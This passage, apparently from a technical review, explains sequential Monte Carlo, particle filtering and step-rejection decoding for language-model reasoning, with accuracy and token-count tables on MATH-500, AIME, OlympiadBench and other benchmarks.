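If one particle's forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.2, their weights are 2 and 0.5, and the first gets four times as many copies on average. When a trace is finished, V(z) replaces the forecast. If the program never resamples, the product of the weights along each trace is V(z) divided by a constant, and the method is weighted voting.

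Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed this method for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using learned forecasts that statisticians call twist functions. They trained the forecasts to be higher on beginnings of text from the target distribution than on beginnings from the current approximation. Poor forecasts increase the number of particles needed but don't change the final target, because the last weight uses the finished text's own score. Zhao and colleagues used the method to find undesirable outputs, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill gaps in text. Feng and colleagues applied it to mathematics later that year.

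Resampling reduces variety, because copies share all their earlier steps and later rounds make copies of copies. Even with equal weights, drawing 25 particles with replacement from 25 leaves out about nine of them. After eight rounds, all 25 descend from about five of the originals, and unequal weights speed this up. *Online Particle Smoothing with Application to Map-matching* (2020) describes the end point, where the early part of the sequence is a single particle duplicated N times. If that shared beginning contains a mistake, all N votes may be wrong. The effective sample size does not reveal this loss of variety after resampling, because it depends only on the weights, which resampling makes equal.

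Less frequent resampling preserves more ancestors. But *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) notes that without any resampling, the variance usually grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A common compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Wang, Deng and colleagues also choose which prefixes to copy before drawing the next token, so the copies can differ immediately.

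The overconfidence that Park and colleagues measured in step verifiers worsens the collapse. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that inflated scores early in a trace concentrate the resampling on a few particles, and that runs with a higher effective sample size were more accurate. Their remedy evens out the resampling probabilities during the first half of a trace whenever the effective sample size drops to half of N or less. On 128 MATH-500 problems, this raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 70.3% to 71.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

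### Particle filtering with a ready-made verifier

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rollout Roulette* that particle filtering can work without training any forecasts. They score each partial solution with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and resample with probability proportional to exp(score). At the end, they rerank the answers with an outcome reward model and return the one with the highest score.

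Unlike the weights derived above, these resampling weights use the new score itself instead of its ratio to the old one. If the score is a forecast of success, a promising prefix gets the same advantage again at every step. Suppose one prefix scores 0.9 and another 0.5 throughout eight rounds. The first is then favoured by a factor of exp(8 × 0.4), or about 25, although it is only 1.8 times as likely to succeed.

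Puri and colleagues also state that the expected accuracy of the weighted particles equals the accuracy under the target distribution, for any number of particles. This can't be true in general, because with one particle the expected accuracy equals the unmodified model's accuracy.

The table gives their main results with a budget of 32 traces. Each cell shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved, then the number of AIME 2024 problems solved out of 30. DVTS is a form of beam search that runs separate searches in several subtrees.

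| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace, likeliest tokens | 54.4, 1 | 70.0, 3 | 79.6, 5 |
| Majority voting | 61.0, 2 | 79.6, 6 | 84.0, 4 |
| Reranking | 67.8, 1 | 81.8, 4 | 82.6, 5 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2, 2 | 82.6, 4 | 83.0, 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2, 5 | 83.0, 4 | 86.9, 7 |
| DVTS | 76.6, 4 | 82.8, 5 | 84.6, 6 |
| Particle filtering | 79.3, 6 | 84.6, 7 | 87.7, 10 |

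Particle filtering scored highest in every column. On MATH-500, it beat weighted best-of-N by 10.1 points with the general model but by only 2.0 with the mathematical model of the same size, which was already much more accurate on a single attempt.

Puri and colleagues also claim that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times better than deterministic search, based on comparisons with DVTS. To match particle filtering with a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B. The claim is therefore about the number of traces needed to reach one level of accuracy, and it doesn't apply to voting.

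Particle filtering doesn't consistently beat beam search either. In tests by Giannone and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, beam search scored 62.5% on MATH-500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while ordinary particle filtering scored 60.2%.

### Why sequential Monte Carlo needs many particles

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on how far the output of sequential Monte Carlo can be from the correctness posterior. With perfect forecasts, the total variation distance, which is the largest possible error in the probability of any event, is at most

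H √(C/N)

where H is the number of steps, and C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the chance of success. For ten steps and C = 2, it takes 20,000 particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The bound may be loose, but they also prove that the number of particles must grow at least as fast as √H, even with perfect forecasts.

Resampling compares each particle only with the others in the sample, so some particles survive even if all of them have taken bad steps. Rejection sampling avoids this by judging each proposed step on its own and drawing again until it accepts one. With perfect forecasts, a single particle guided this way follows the correctness posterior exactly. Golowich and colleagues show that when forecasts are imperfect, no method of this kind with a fixed number of particles can guarantee good results for traces of every length unless it looks ahead.

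They also tested sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles on MATH-500, running it 100 times per problem and returning the highest-scoring particle each time. It was at least as accurate as reranking 32 independent traces on the vast majority of problems. But on ten problems they examined more closely, making the verifier's scores more extreme often raised accuracy while moving the particles' distribution further from the posterior. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution, which is acceptable when the method only has to find the right answer.

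### Accepting or rejecting each step

The decoder of Fadeeva and colleagues uses rejection sampling. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with probability

w = (V × Q̂)^α

where Q̂ is the learned forecast. If the program rejects the step, the model proposes another from the same prefix. At α = 1, an accepted step follows the ideal rule exactly, provided that the estimates are right.

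After five rejections, the program chooses one of the five rejected steps with probability proportional to w/(1 − w). A proposed step is rejected with probability 1 − w, so steps with a high w are underrepresented among the five, and dividing by 1 − w corrects for this. The result is still approximate because there are only five candidates.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the fallback happened at 46% of steps on average across five benchmarks at α = 1, 67% at α = 10 and 71% at α = 20, although Fadeeva and colleagues describe it as relatively infrequent. On MATH, the subject the verifier was trained on, the rates were 11%, 20% and 26%. On CommonsenseQA they were 64%, 83% and 86%, so outside mathematics the program usually chooses among five rejected steps instead of accepting one.

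The decoder makes a second approximation at high α. For the last factor, it uses the average success rate raised to the power α, whereas the exact factor would be the average of V^α over continuations. If half of the continuations are certainly right and half certainly wrong, the exact factor is 0.5 for any α, but the decoder's factor at α = 10 is about 0.001. The decoder therefore favours nearly certain prefixes much more strongly than its stated target does.

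The program writes five traces independently in this way and takes a plain majority vote. Equal votes are correct because the traces already come approximately from the posterior, so their importance weights are equal. Weighting the votes by V(z) would count the verifier's score twice. In the running example, this would raise A's share from 56% to 77%, which is the share for α = 2. Independent traces also have no common ancestors, so the collapse of sequential Monte Carlo can't occur.

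### Accuracy and token counts

Fadeeva and colleagues tested their decoder on 500 MATH problems, 675 OlympiadBench problems, 500 questions each from ScienceQA and CommonsenseQA, and 100 Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly, averaged over five runs, and the number of tokens it generated per question. Both kinds of voting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo used 25 traces. Beam search kept five prefixes and generated five candidates from each.

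| Method | MATH | Olympiad | Science | Common sense | Knights | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 587 |
| Majority voting | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Weighted voting | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search, step scores | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
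| Beam search, forecasts | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 12,337 |
| Beam search, forecasts, then a vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 60.7 | 12,639 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 78.7 | 42.4 | 65.2 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 15,045 |
| Step rejection, α = 1 | 80.1 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 10,138 |
| Step rejection, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

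At α = 1, the setting that targets the correctness posterior, the decoder was as accurate as weighted voting and wrote about a third fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy came from raising α, and weighted voting had no such adjustment. Nearly half of the 3.7-point lead at α = 10 came from the 100 logic puzzles. When weighted voting used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, it got 65.3% on the puzzles and 61.1% on average, which reduced the lead to 2.0 points.

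Beam search with only step scores did worse than a single trace on average, and much worse on the science questions. Adding the forecasts raised beam search from 46.0% to 53.6%. Step rejection depended less on having both signals. At α = 10, it got 61.8% with only the step scores and 62.4% with only the forecasts.

The next table gives the average accuracy over the same benchmarks for two other generators, and for Qwen with ReProbe, a small verifier that reads the generator's internal activations. The numbers in brackets are thousands of tokens per question.

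| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen with ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 54.2 (15.3) | 67.0 (21.6) | 55.5 (16.0) |
| Weighted voting | 55.3 (15.3) | 70.2 (21.6) | 55.0 (16.0) |
| Beam search, forecasts | 55.2 (15.6) | 67.0 (11.3) | 42.6 (20.5) |
| Beam search, forecasts, then a vote | 61.1 (15.3) | 66.8 (11.6) | 52.3 (20.6) |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 56.5 (15.9) | 69.1 (16.3) | 49.5 (12.8) |
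| Step rejection, α = 1 | 60.8 (28.7) | 70.3 (18.8) | 53.7 (10.9) |
| Step rejection, α = 10 | 62.5 (33.0) | 69.7 (19.7) | 54.9 (11.2) |
| Step rejection, α = 20 | 63.3 (33.3) | 70.4 (19.7) | 56.2 (11.7) |

With Llama, the weakest generator on a single attempt, step rejection was clearly more accurate than weighted voting but used about twice as many tokens. With Gemma, it was barely more accurate. On these benchmarks, weighting by ReProbe's scores made the vote slightly less accurate, and step rejection with ReProbe beat majority voting only at α = 20, where it used about 27% fewer tokens. Token counts exclude the verifiers' computation. For Qwen with the larger verifier, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that step rejection at α = 10 takes about 15% more computation than weighted voting. Their estimate assumes that the step verifier and the forecast share most of their calculations, which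 they didn't in the implementation.

They also measured how varied the traces were on 100 problems each from MATH and OlympiadBench, using one minus the average textual similarity between traces for the same problem. On OlympiadBench, ordinary sampling scored 0.55, step rejection at α = 5 scored 0.44, and the two kinds of beam search scored 0.17 and 0.18. Step rejection produced at least one correct trace for 52 of the OlympiadBench problems, compared with 46 for ordinary sampling and 43 to 46 for beam search. It produced no correct trace for the other 48.
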